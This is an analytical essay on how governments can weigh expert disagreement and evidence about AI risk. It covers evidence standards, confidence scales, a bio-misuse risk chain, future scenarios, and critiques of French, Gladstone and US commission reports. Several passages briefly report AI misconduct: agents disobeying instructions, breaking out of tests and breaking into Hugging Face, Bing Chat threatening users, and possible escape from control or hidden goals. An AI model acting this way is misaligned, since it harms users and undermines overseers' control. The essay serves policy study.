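Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. LeCun has called such fears "complete B.S." The three are arguing about several questions at once, and evidence can settle some of them, so the science can still help a minister faced with their disagreement.

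Bengio worries about agents that pursue their own goals. Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and developers do not know how to guarantee that a very capable agent will have safe goals. LeCun argues that language models understand the physical world too poorly to reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He also thinks that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and that engineers will build limits into future systems as they improve them.

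| Question | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Have AI agents disobeyed instructions or broken out of tests? | Fact | Logs, incident records and repeated experiments |
| Can today's kind of model plan and act reliably in the physical world? | Fact | Tests on unfamiliar tasks |
| Will more capable agents escape human control by 2035? | Forecast | Dated predictions, each with the evidence that would change it |
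| Will engineers find reliable safeguards in time? | Forecast | Progress on named technical problems |
| How small must the chance of disaster be before a government accepts it? | Values | Public and political debate |
| Who should bear the cost of precautions? | Values | Public and political debate |

Tests and records are better evidence on the factual questions than opinions are. A scientist can accept that agents under test broke into Hugging Face and still share LeCun's optimism about future safeguards. AI models' recent results in mathematics weaken any argument that they can't reason, but provide much less evidence about whether they understand the physical world.

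Two people can accept the same facts and still make different forecasts. An assessor can ask scientists who disagree, such as LeCun and Bengio, each to give a probability and name an observation that could be made within two years and would change it. If both named the same experiment but expected different results, a government could fund that experiment. If neither could name one, the assessor should report that new evidence is unlikely to resolve the dispute soon.

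Disputes about values can look technical. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues judged that disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks was largely empirical, while disagreement about who is responsible for them was largely normative, or about what people ought to do. More data might show which hospitals depend on one cloud provider, but not whether the provider, the hospital or the AI developer should pay for a failure.

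In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Such concern is too common to call fringe, but giving disaster a 10% chance is far from expecting it, and about half or more of the researchers gave a lower figure. Quoting Bengio in one paragraph and LeCun in the next would therefore wrongly suggest that the field splits evenly between them, while writing that "experts agree AI could be catastrophic" would overstate how much researchers agree.

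A report can present expert disagreement in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "We asked 40 specialists to estimate the chance that people will lose control of an AI system by 2035, causing at least 1,000 deaths. Their estimates ran from 0.01% to 60%, with a median of 4%. Most of the difference came from whether they expected current training methods to produce agents with hidden goals. Six rejected the question as too speculative." The passage includes the range, the main cause of disagreement and the number of specialists who would not answer. It gives famous experts' estimates no extra weight, and it leaves ministers to decide whether a 4% chance is acceptable.

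## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

A minister who reads that specialists put the chance of a disaster at 4% still has to decide whether that figure is reliable enough to act on. That depends partly on the action. Fairly weak evidence is enough to name a risk in a report, where a mistake does little more than misdirect some attention, but a ban needs stronger evidence because a mistake would do much more harm and may be hard to undo.

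### How strong the evidence must be

The UN panel restated the evidence dilemma in a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that governments may get clear evidence of a harm only when they can no longer prevent it.

An invented example shows what the choice between acting early and waiting depends on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new risk is real. If it is, it will cost the country £200 million a year until the government adopts a safeguard that stops the harm completely and costs £20 million a year. Researchers will know for certain in a year. The expected costs over ten years are:

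- **Act now, and drop the safeguard if the risk is not real:** £20 million for the first year, plus a 20% chance of paying £180 million for the other nine, which makes £56 million.
- **Wait a year:** a 20% chance of losing £200 million, plus a 20% chance of paying £180 million afterwards, which makes £76 million.
- **Act now with a safeguard that the government can't drop:** £200 million.

On the same evidence, acting early is the cheapest choice if the government can reverse the decision and the most expensive if it can't. If the safeguard cost more than £40 million a year, waiting would be cheaper than acting early even if the decision were reversible.

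The example assumes that the evidence will arrive on schedule whatever the government does. Much of the argument over evidence-based AI policy is about whether that is true.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policy. Bommasani has since defined rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, and thinks governments should pursue it aggressively because it tends to emerge slowly.

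Governments have good reasons to require strong evidence before imposing restrictions. A restriction based on a mistaken fear could delay useful medicines and make the next warning harder to believe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them against, and that governments should not act on such speculative numbers.

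In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that a high standard of evidence can stop the evidence from appearing at all. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A clean record can precede a disaster, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986. By the method used earlier for AI tests, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

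Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded further research as a way to delay regulation. They found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong. Casper and colleagues' own list of biases is rather one-sided, since almost every item would lead researchers to understate risk. Organisations that get more funding when AI looks dangerous have the opposite incentive, and an assessor should allow for both.

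The most useful idea from Casper and colleagues is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to introduce the labels sooner, because they produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures for AI, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place and Britain had one, its AI institute. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed pre-release safety evidence among Britain's gaps.

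Casper and colleagues call the cost of mandatory registration practically negligible compared with the large-scale risks of AI. They should instead compare the paperwork with how much registration would reduce those risks, which could be a small amount. Their stronger argument is that the largest developers have already promised to take many of these steps.

Newsom had meanwhile asked three academics to lead a report on how California should govern AI. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, and the final version came out four months after Casper and colleagues' criticism. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes more than observed harm, since people can reliably predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They recommend modelling, simulation and comparison with history. For example, ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy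 while the company publicly called such projections speculative. They cite the internet as a missed opportunity. Specialists were writing about weak computer security by 1976, and in 1988 the Morris worm, a student's experimental program, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was very hard to replace.

Both methods deserve more caution with AI. Climate modellers could start from well-tested physics, but no comparable theory predicts what a more capable AI agent will do, so a model of AI risk mostly works out the consequences of its author's assumptions. Historical comparisons can mislead because of which cases are chosen. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that no two situations are entirely parallel, and they include successes such as seat belts and building codes. But they chose moments when regulation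 could have changed the outcome, and none of their main cases involves a government that acted early on a fear that proved false. An assessor who uses history should look for false alarms too, because otherwise every comparison will favour early action.

By mid-2025 the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both wanted companies to disclose more and supported outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, and the 2024 article sets a high standard of evidence only for highly committal rules. The hard case is a risk that would be severe if real, has weak evidence behind it, and could be reduced only by a committal measure such as stopping a model's release. More argument about evidence won't settle that case, because the decision depends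 on whether a country would rather risk acting on a false alarm or failing to prevent a disaster.

A government can have low confidence that a risk is real and still be highly confident that a £1 million precaution is worth buying. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) scores confidence that an action is warranted separately from confidence that a claim is true. Low-cost precautions are often available. In October 2026, for example, Britain's AI minister announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Narayan (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government must prepare for "the possibility of serious incidents". If none occur, the government can give the team other work.

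### Rating a piece of evidence

Medicine has a well-tested way to rate evidence, called GRADE. Reviewers start by rating randomised trials as high and observational studies as low. They then lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates, or signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers give a reason for each change, so a reader who disagrees with the rating can find the step they dispute.

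Applying GRADE mechanically would give a low rating to nearly all evidence on AI risk, because little of it comes from randomised trials. However, GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, and it allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence in some cases, such as when a patient may die without treatment. Medicine is therefore a poor precedent for refusing to act until the evidence is strong.

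The International AI Safety Report has a looser method. Bommasani notes that it does not require peer review, and that its writers judge sources by originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations. Openness is a good test, but originality and impact are weaker ones because a surprising result attracts attention whether or not it is right. Government assessors would do better to ask five questions about each piece of evidence.

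Evidence can be weighed by how directly it bears on a claim and by its quality. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that test makers often describe a model's resistance to particular prompts as if it were safety in general. Such a result is direct evidence of how the model handles those prompts, but only indirect evidence of how it would handle a patient attacker who writes new ones. The survey also finds that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure with no margin of error, which lowers the quality of the evidence.

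A study's quality depends mostly on whether it would have produced a different result if the claim were false. A trial too small to detect an effect, for example, fails this test.

Consistency means that separate studies agree. When they don't, the assessor should check whether they measured the same thing before lowering the rating, as with the American and Canadian studies of young workers.

Assessors can easily overestimate how independent two reports are, which can make them too confident. Suppose an assessor thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second report of the same strength, from people who investigated separately, raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 25%.

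The age of evidence matters more for AI than for most subjects, and it affects positive and negative results differently. If a model could do something dangerous in 2025, a more capable model can probably do it now, unless its developer has added safeguards. But a 2025 model's inability to do it is weak evidence that current models can't. Reassuring results about capability therefore go out of date sooner than worrying ones, and an assessor should set an earlier date for reviewing them.

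It is better to give an overall rating and name the fault that lowered it most than to add the five ratings into one score. A flawless, recent and independent study of the wrong question would get four good marks out of five and still be of little use.

### Likelihood and confidence

An assessor may put the chance of an AI disaster at 50% only because nobody knows, so a report should rate likelihood and confidence separately.

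The IPCC has a scale for each. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. As *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) explains, IPCC authors choose a level by considering the quality and quantity of the evidence and how far experts agree. Its likelihood scale ties words to percentages. American and British intelligence analysts do this too, but with different percentages:

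| Body | "Likely" | Next stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | "Very likely": 90–100% |
| American intelligence agencies | 55–80% | "Very likely": 80–95% |
| British intelligence agencies | 55–75% | "Highly likely": 80–90% |

British and American intelligence analysts would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but the IPCC would not. A government assessment that draws on all three sources should convert their terms to percentages and print these beside the words every time.

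American intelligence standards also forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. When analysts write "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely", many readers will merge the two into a vague "probably". Two sentences work better: "An attack of this kind is highly unlikely by the end of 2028 (10–20%). Our confidence in this estimate is low, because it relies on two laboratory studies and no incident records."

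Low confidence in an estimate means that the true figure could be well above or below it, whether the estimated likelihood is high or low, so a range is more honest than a single number. An estimate of 10% might mean 8–12% with good evidence but 1–40% with poor evidence. A minister could reasonably make a decision based on the first range but pay for more research if given the second. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), the main purpose of rating the strength of knowledge is to help people outside the assessment team decide whether to gather more data or change a plan. Even an excellent assessment can get a low rating if there is little evidence on the subject, so the rating is not a criticism of the assessors.

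The IPCC's final reports mostly omit statements with very low confidence because they lack evidence. AI assessors should be careful about copying this practice. It probably does little harm in a field with many thousands of studies, but the worst outcomes from AI tend to have the thinnest evidence, so leaving them out would make a report more reassuring than it should be. IPCC guidance allows such statements in areas of major concern if the authors explain why they included them, and an AI assessment will often need that exception.

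### One finding, link by link

A rating is useful only if it changes the wording. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a way to do this by writing a claim as

*C* = Claim(*h*, *s*, *b*, *m*)

where *h* is the hypothesis, *s* is the strength of the claim, *b* is the boundary within which it applies, and *m* is its status, such as possible, supported or demonstrated. If the evidence does not support a sentence, the writer can adjust any of the four. "AI enables amateurs to do advanced biology" might become "In one study, AI helped amateurs answer biology questions", which has a weaker claim and a narrower boundary. The rule covers implied claims too. A careful paragraph under the heading "The AI bioweapons threat" implies something that the paragraph may not support.

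The table uses the five links of the risk chain to break down the finding that AI helps a novice cause biological harm. The ratings describe the public evidence for each link, not the probability that the link holds.

| Link | Type of source | Rating | Main gap | Sentence the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | Knowledge tests; developers' own evaluations | High for knowledge, low for guiding a whole project | Tests mostly ask for answers, not practical work | "Leading models can answer difficult questions about laboratory biology, on some tests better than specialists." |
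| A novice can get it | Tests of safeguards; records of which models are public | Moderate | Little public data on how often determined users succeed | "Safeguards stop many harmful requests but not all, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded." |
| It improves on existing tools | One large laboratory trial; studies of computer tasks | Low | Older models, few successes to compare, no skilled users | "AI helped novices with biology questions on a computer. Whether it helps them in a laboratory is uncertain." |
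| Defences fail | Biologists; suppliers' records; government audits, often secret | Very low | Nobody has shown how far material barriers would stop a novice with AI help | "Public evidence does not show how well existing barriers would work." |
| Harm follows | Past outbreaks and attacks; models of how disease spreads | High that severe harm is possible, low on how much a novice would cause | Historical cases mostly predate capable AI | "A biological attack could cause severe harm, but its likely scale is very uncertain." |

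The capability link has the most evidence, which fits Casper and colleagues' point that researchers study what is easy to measure. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. They also cite OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Because that statement is a company's forecast about its own products, the table should not give it the same weight as the o3 result, which is a measurement.

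Developers' precautions also need careful interpretation. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. This is evidence that the companies' tests could not settle the question, though a critic might call it marketing and a campaigner might cite it as proof of danger. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't raise confidence in the improvement link from low to moderate.

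The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit from AI, also justifies only a small change of mind. Suppose an assessor had thought there was a 30% chance that AI doubles a novice's odds of success, and a 70% chance that it makes no difference. The trial would have missed a doubling about 64% of the time, and would have found nothing about 95% of the time if there was nothing to find. The revised probability is

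(0.30 × 0.64) ÷ (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

The assessor should therefore lower their estimate from 30% to about 22%. If a newspaper accurately reported that the trial found no significant effect, most of its readers would lower theirs by far more.

The rating for the whole chain should be no higher than the rating for its weakest essential link, which here is the link about defences. GRADE uses a similar rule when a recommendation depends on several outcomes. A fair overall finding would read: "AI may be able to help a novice cause serious biological harm. We have very low confidence in any estimate of how likely this is, mainly because public evidence does not show how well existing barriers work." An assessor with access to secret audits of those barriers might be able to raise the rating.

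This finding would be too weak to justify a ban on AI in biology. It could still justify better monitoring of disease outbreaks, which would be worth considering even if the AI risk were zero because it also protects people against natural epidemics. Officials can also use the finding to decide where to spend research money, since an audit of defences could change the whole rating and another knowledge test would add little.

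### Five futures for 2030

Some questions about the future have no evidence to rate, because nobody can yet test a model from 2030 or survey the people who will use it. Governments can use scenarios, which are structured accounts of several plausible futures, to explore such questions. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five for British officials. The last column of the table below applies each one to a policy against biological misuse.

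| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Question for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, few organisations adopt AI widely, and security measures contain most harms | Is it still worth the money if little changes? |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but AI spreads widely and security measures struggle | Does it work when people run capable models that no company monitors? |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues, and international standards keep systems mostly secure | Does it depend on other countries keeping to the standards? |
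| Transformation Economy | Progress continues, and AI does most tasks without people | Would anyone notice a suspicious order if AI processed it? |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and developers neglect safety in a race | Does it assume that attackers will lack expertise? |

A policy that relies on companies to watch their users' accounts might do well in the Augmented Growth scenario and fail in Open Frontier. Officials can learn this without knowing which scenario is more likely. They may prefer a policy that works tolerably in all five scenarios, even if it is not the best in any.

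The way officials built the scenarios explains why they are not forecasts. For the first set, in 2023, they worked with more than 70 experts and identified five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The officials removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 version keeps this approach but adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

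The experts chose the five scenarios for variety, so the share of scenarios in which something happens does not indicate how likely it is. For example, progress slows in two of the five, but that does not make a slowdown 40% likely. The Government Office for Science treats estimating likelihood as outside its scope, and it expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against them. A detailed scenario can seem more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

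Even so, the document's key findings include forecasts that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the frontier. An assessor who uses these forecasts should give each a likelihood and a confidence level, as with any other prediction.

The Government Office for Science also argues that collecting more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind. This is true of some questions, such as how governments will treat each other in 2030, but less true of others. Officials can measure each year how many firms use AI, how far open models trail closed ones, and how often testers get past safeguards. If open models started to catch up quickly, the questions Open Frontier raises would become more urgent. Scenarios are therefore a good source of ideas for what to monitor.

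### Keeping the assessment current

An outsider should be able to trace how an assessment's authors got from the evidence to their stated confidence, which *The AI Evaluability Gap* calls auditability. The authors can number each finding and list in an annex its source, the source's date, the passage relied on, the rating and the reason for the rating. Citations should lead to the original work. A ministry that took the virologist comparison from the California report would be quoting it second-hand, and could miss which questions were on the test and which specialists took it. Officials should also keep copies of the web pages they cite, since companies revise theirs.

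Outside reviewers usually comment on the text, but they can check the ratings too. Two reviewers could rate each main finding without seeing the authors' rating. If the authors chose "moderate" and both reviewers chose "low", the authors should change the rating or explain publicly why they kept it. Ministries could also easily follow the example of the California report, which was published as a draft in March 2025, opened to comments through a form, and finalized with a section describing the criticisms and the changes made.

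Every assessment also needs a cut-off date, after which the authors stop adding evidence. Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report used work published before December 2025. Two months is quick for such a large document, but Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial after the cut-off. A reader who did not check the date might think the authors had overlooked the largest study of its kind. Authors can list important later evidence in a short note, without rushing to re-rate their findings.

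The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its preliminary report that, in a field moving this fast, "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". The panel also publishes updates outside its annual report, such as its brief on the Hugging Face breach, which came out about ten weeks after the attack. Without quick updates, assessments can become outdated. The Government Office for Science developed its first scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and had replaced them by June 2026. The office cites METR figures showing that, between March 2024 and February 2026, the software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes of work to 12 hours.

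A government should write its triggers for revision into the assessment, while nobody yet knows whom they will embarrass. For the finding on biological harm, they might include:

- A trial with current models shows a clear benefit to novices, or a large one rules out all but a small benefit.
- Government testers find that a model can guide a person through a whole project.
- A model that anyone can download matches one whose developer had added special safeguards.
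- An audit shows that existing barriers work much better or worse than officials assumed.
- Other researchers fail to replicate a study that the finding depends on.

Some of these triggers would raise concern and others would lower it. If every trigger raised concern, the assessment could only become more alarming. Each trigger also needs a named official and a deadline, such as 30 days to publish a new rating or a reason for keeping the old one.

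Likelihood and confidence can change independently when an assessment is revised. A large, careful trial that found no benefit from AI would lower the likelihood and raise the confidence. Finding a serious flaw in an old study might lower the confidence without changing the likelihood. American intelligence standards require analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from the previous one. An AI assessment should do the same, so that ministers don't have to compare two long documents to find what changed.

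Revisions also let the team check how reliable its confidence ratings have been. If it has had to reverse three of the ten findings it rated "high confidence", it has been using the term too freely, and readers should know that before they rely on new findings with the same rating.

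## Judging a report that leaves out AI scientists

Most people who rely on a government AI risk assessment had no part in writing it and have to judge the finished text. They can do this with a source audit, which takes a day or two and needs no access to the authors:

1. List the authors, the interviewees, the reviewers and the researchers whose studies the authors cite. Where a report gives only a number, such as "600 hearings", write "not named".
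2. Mark everyone with first-hand technical knowledge, meaning that they have built, trained or tested AI systems like those in the report. Note their employers too.
3. Choose the five to ten claims that the main recommendations depend on.
4. Find the original source for each claim. Check whether it is the right document, covers the same thing and is still current.
5. Mark each claim as supported, broader than its source, or unsupported.

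An auditor learns more from tracing the report's claims than from counting AI scientists, because a careful official can accurately describe a test someone else ran, and a panel with several AI scientists can still misreport one. Since the auditor chose which claims to trace by their importance, the share that fail isn't an error rate for the whole report. Even if the auditor picked ten claims at random and three failed, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

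### France's AI Commission

In September 2023 the French government appointed an AI Commission to help France become a leader in the technology. The Commission's report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), is mainly a strategy. It makes 25 recommendations and proposes public investment of €5 billion a year for five years. But one chapter answers the question "Should we be afraid of AI?", and it is fair to judge that chapter as a risk assessment.

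The economist Philippe Aghion and the former telecoms executive Anne Bouverot led the Commission. The computer scientist Gaël Varoquaux, one of its 15 members, later said in his talk *AI: from tech to public policy* that it had eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society. Several members were AI scientists. Yann LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joëlle Barral directed research at Google DeepMind. Varoquaux co-founded scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and had supervised Arthur Mensch, who went on to head the AI company Mistral.

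The Commission included AI scientists, but no one known mainly for research on extreme risks, such as people losing control of AI.

Less is public about the other roles. The Commission held 600 hearings with "AI experts and stakeholders", but the report's table of contents shows no annex naming them and no list of outside reviewers. A chart of the team's expertise gives a figure between 22 and 25 for each of five broad areas. If the chart counts the 15 members and 15 rapporteurs, it generously treats the average person as an expert in almost four of the five areas. None of the areas is AI safety or model testing.

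The Commission sorts the risks into imperfections, malicious use and systemic risks. It states that today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity. It says worse prospects are "still hypothetical and may never materialize" but call for vigilance, so France should be able to evaluate the most advanced systems. A diagram lists "critical emergent behavior" among the risks, but the chapter never explains what that is or how it could happen. The reassurance about today's AI is also of limited use in a five-year plan, since ministers needed to know about the models that would exist by the end of it.

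In a counter-report, critics concerned with AI safety accused the Commission of excluding safety specialists and their views, confusing two open letters, and failing to anticipate AI that surpasses people.

The charge about the letters is correct. The Commission describes a statement from spring 2023 that called preventing human extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023. But the footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. The Commission also says 60 people signed, but the May statement had more than 350 signatories when it came out.

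The charge about anticipation is mostly wrong. In a later chapter, the Commission asks "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?" and answers yes. It expects machines to overtake people in more and more areas, and AI to support people in every task by the end of the decade. The critics would have had a better case against the details. The Commission asserts that superiority "will not be sudden" without citing evidence, and its description of a bad future includes weakened democracy, displaced workers and concentrated power but not loss of control.

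The complaint about excluded views is harder to assess. It is true of the Commission's membership, at least on extreme risks. Nobody can check whether it is true of the hearings without the names of the people heard, and a few of the 600 hearings may well have been with safety researchers. The members gave the report their "general approval", which the Commission describes as a majority consensus, so some members may have disagreed with parts of it, but readers can't tell which parts.

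The table traces five of the Commission's claims to their sources.

| Claim | Source the Commission gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts called preventing extinction from AI a global priority | An open letter asking for a pause in AI development | True, but the wrong source |
| AI does not seem to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search does | A RAND study of biological attacks | Much broader than its source |
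| No evidence suggests that open models pose greater biological or cyber risks than closed ones | The same RAND study for biology, and nothing for cyber risks | Unsupported |
| AI will overtake people gradually | None | Opinion |
| AI could add €250–420 billion to France's GDP in ten years | A comparison with electricity and digital technology | Supported only if AI resembles one of them |

The second claim is the most serious failure. RAND, an American research organisation, asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet and a language model and others with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. The study was small, used 2023 models and did not cover chemical weapons, and nobody in it tried to produce anything. An accurate sentence would have been: "In one small study, language models did not measurably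 improve plans for a biological attack."

The economic chapters contain similar errors, even though an economist co-chaired the Commission, so the missing safety specialists may not be the cause. The Commission estimates that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, but later refers back to a "1.5-point annual gain". It also gives the ten-year gain as at most €420 billion, and two pages later as €500 billion. The team was probably in a hurry and left in some figures from an older draft. The confused letters may have the same cause.

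The conclusion about open models, which others can download and modify, has a different problem. The Commission concluded that such models pose no significant additional risk and recommended public support for them, but three of its members had ties to companies that released them. LeCun worked for Meta, Mensch worked for Mistral, and Cédric O, a former digital minister, was an adviser to Mistral. The Commission does give real arguments, such as that outsiders can inspect an open model and help to fix it. But it also argues that restricting open models would not reduce the risk, because models that can already do the harm are widely available. That is true of the models of 2024, but it does not apply to a more dangerous model that nobody has released yet.

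Varoquaux acknowledged such pressures in his talk. He said that "everybody is a lobbyist" and cited Upton Sinclair's remark that people struggle to understand something if their pay depends on not understanding it.

French parliamentarians later questioned the two co-chairs. In the published record of the Assemblée nationale, the opening speaker asks for their overall vision and announces further questions about funding, data and the data protection authority, which are the report's own priorities. Members of parliament who want to test how a report treats risk need to ask questions that the report doesn't raise.

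### The Gladstone report

Gladstone AI, by contrast, took extreme risks very seriously in its report for the US State Department and spoke to many people with first-hand knowledge, but readers can't check what most of them said.

The State Department paid about $250,000 for the work. Two of the three authors, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had trained as physicists and run a mentoring company for data scientists. The third, Mark Beall, had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon. They interviewed more than 200 people, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Most government assessors get less access to frontier developers than this, and some of the people interviewed would not have spoken under their own names.

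The report's most striking numbers come from only a few of those people. The authors asked some staff at frontier companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The authors warned that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias, but readers who saw the figures in a headline would not have seen the warning.

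If the yearly chance stayed the same, the lowest answer Gladstone AI received, 4% a year, would become 18% over five years, and 20% a year would become 67%. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the highest average estimate for any risk over five years was about 21%, and that panel could count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe. Gladstone AI's lowest answer is therefore close to the panel's average for the risk it rated highest.

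No such incident happened in 2024, but this is only weak evidence against the estimates. If the true chance had been 20%, there would still have been an 80% chance of no incident that year. The problem is the method, because the authors did not define the event precisely and the people most willing to give a figure may have been the most alarmed.

The report recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It also recommended that the government urgently consider banning publication of the inner workings of powerful models, with possible prison sentences for violators. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on computing power. Supporters of open models objected to the publication ban.

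Allen's criticism is about politics, and the risk could be real even if Congress would never pass the law. For an auditor, the more relevant objection is that a proposal to imprison people needs better evidence than anonymous interviews. The interviews were a good reason to investigate further. The State Department could have asked a few government scientists to talk to the same people and look at the test results behind their fears.

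### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. Under the proposal, which topped the commission's annual list, Congress would give the government power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project its highest priority for supplies.

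Congressional leaders appoint the 12 commissioners, who are mostly former officials and specialists in trade, security and China. None was an AI scientist. The commission did have access to technical advice, since it holds hearings with outside witnesses. Its 2024 report has a chapter on emerging technologies that covers AI along with fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology.

The proposal depends on at least four claims: that a large project could build AGI within a useful time, that China is trying to build it first, that public money would decide who wins, and that the winner could control the result. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of the second claim and argued in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the report had none. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but that is an assertion by a supporter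 of the proposal. The fourth claim gets even less attention, since neither of the recommendation's specific actions deals with keeping the system under control.

Even the goal is unclear, because the commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that only matched an average adult at every cognitive task could meet the first half of this definition but would fail the second. Getting from the first standard to the second could take years of work and many billions of dollars.

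Scientists did the technical assessment before the original Manhattan Project began. In 1941 a committee of British physicists, known as MAUD, estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and described how to separate the isotope. Their estimate was rough, but other physicists could check it. The commissioners published no such calculation for AGI, and perhaps nobody could have produced one.

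AI has improved faster since 2024 than most forecasters expected, which makes the first claim look more plausible than it did then. A recommendation made on little evidence can still turn out to be right. But progress in American laboratories is not evidence of what the Chinese government intended in 2024.

More AI scientists might not have fixed the proposal. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI scientist Dan Hendrycks, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that a government race to build superintelligence could provoke rivals into sabotaging the project. An expert on nuclear strategy could have told the commissioners the same thing. The commissioners needed AI scientists to assess the claims about feasibility and control, and China specialists to assess the claim about Beijing's intentions.

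### The report the White House has commissioned

The risk report that the White House's AI task force commissioned from the President's council of science advisers (PCAST) will cover three areas, according to Gold:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful uses
- "model control and accountability"

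The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, to work out how the government should handle AI. The announcement doesn't give a separate deadline for the science advisers, though they would have to finish earlier for the task force to use their work.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's four leaders are Jay Clayton (the director of national intelligence), Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. They come from law, investment and business, and none is an AI scientist. That matters less than it would for the people writing the report, because the report is written for the leaders.

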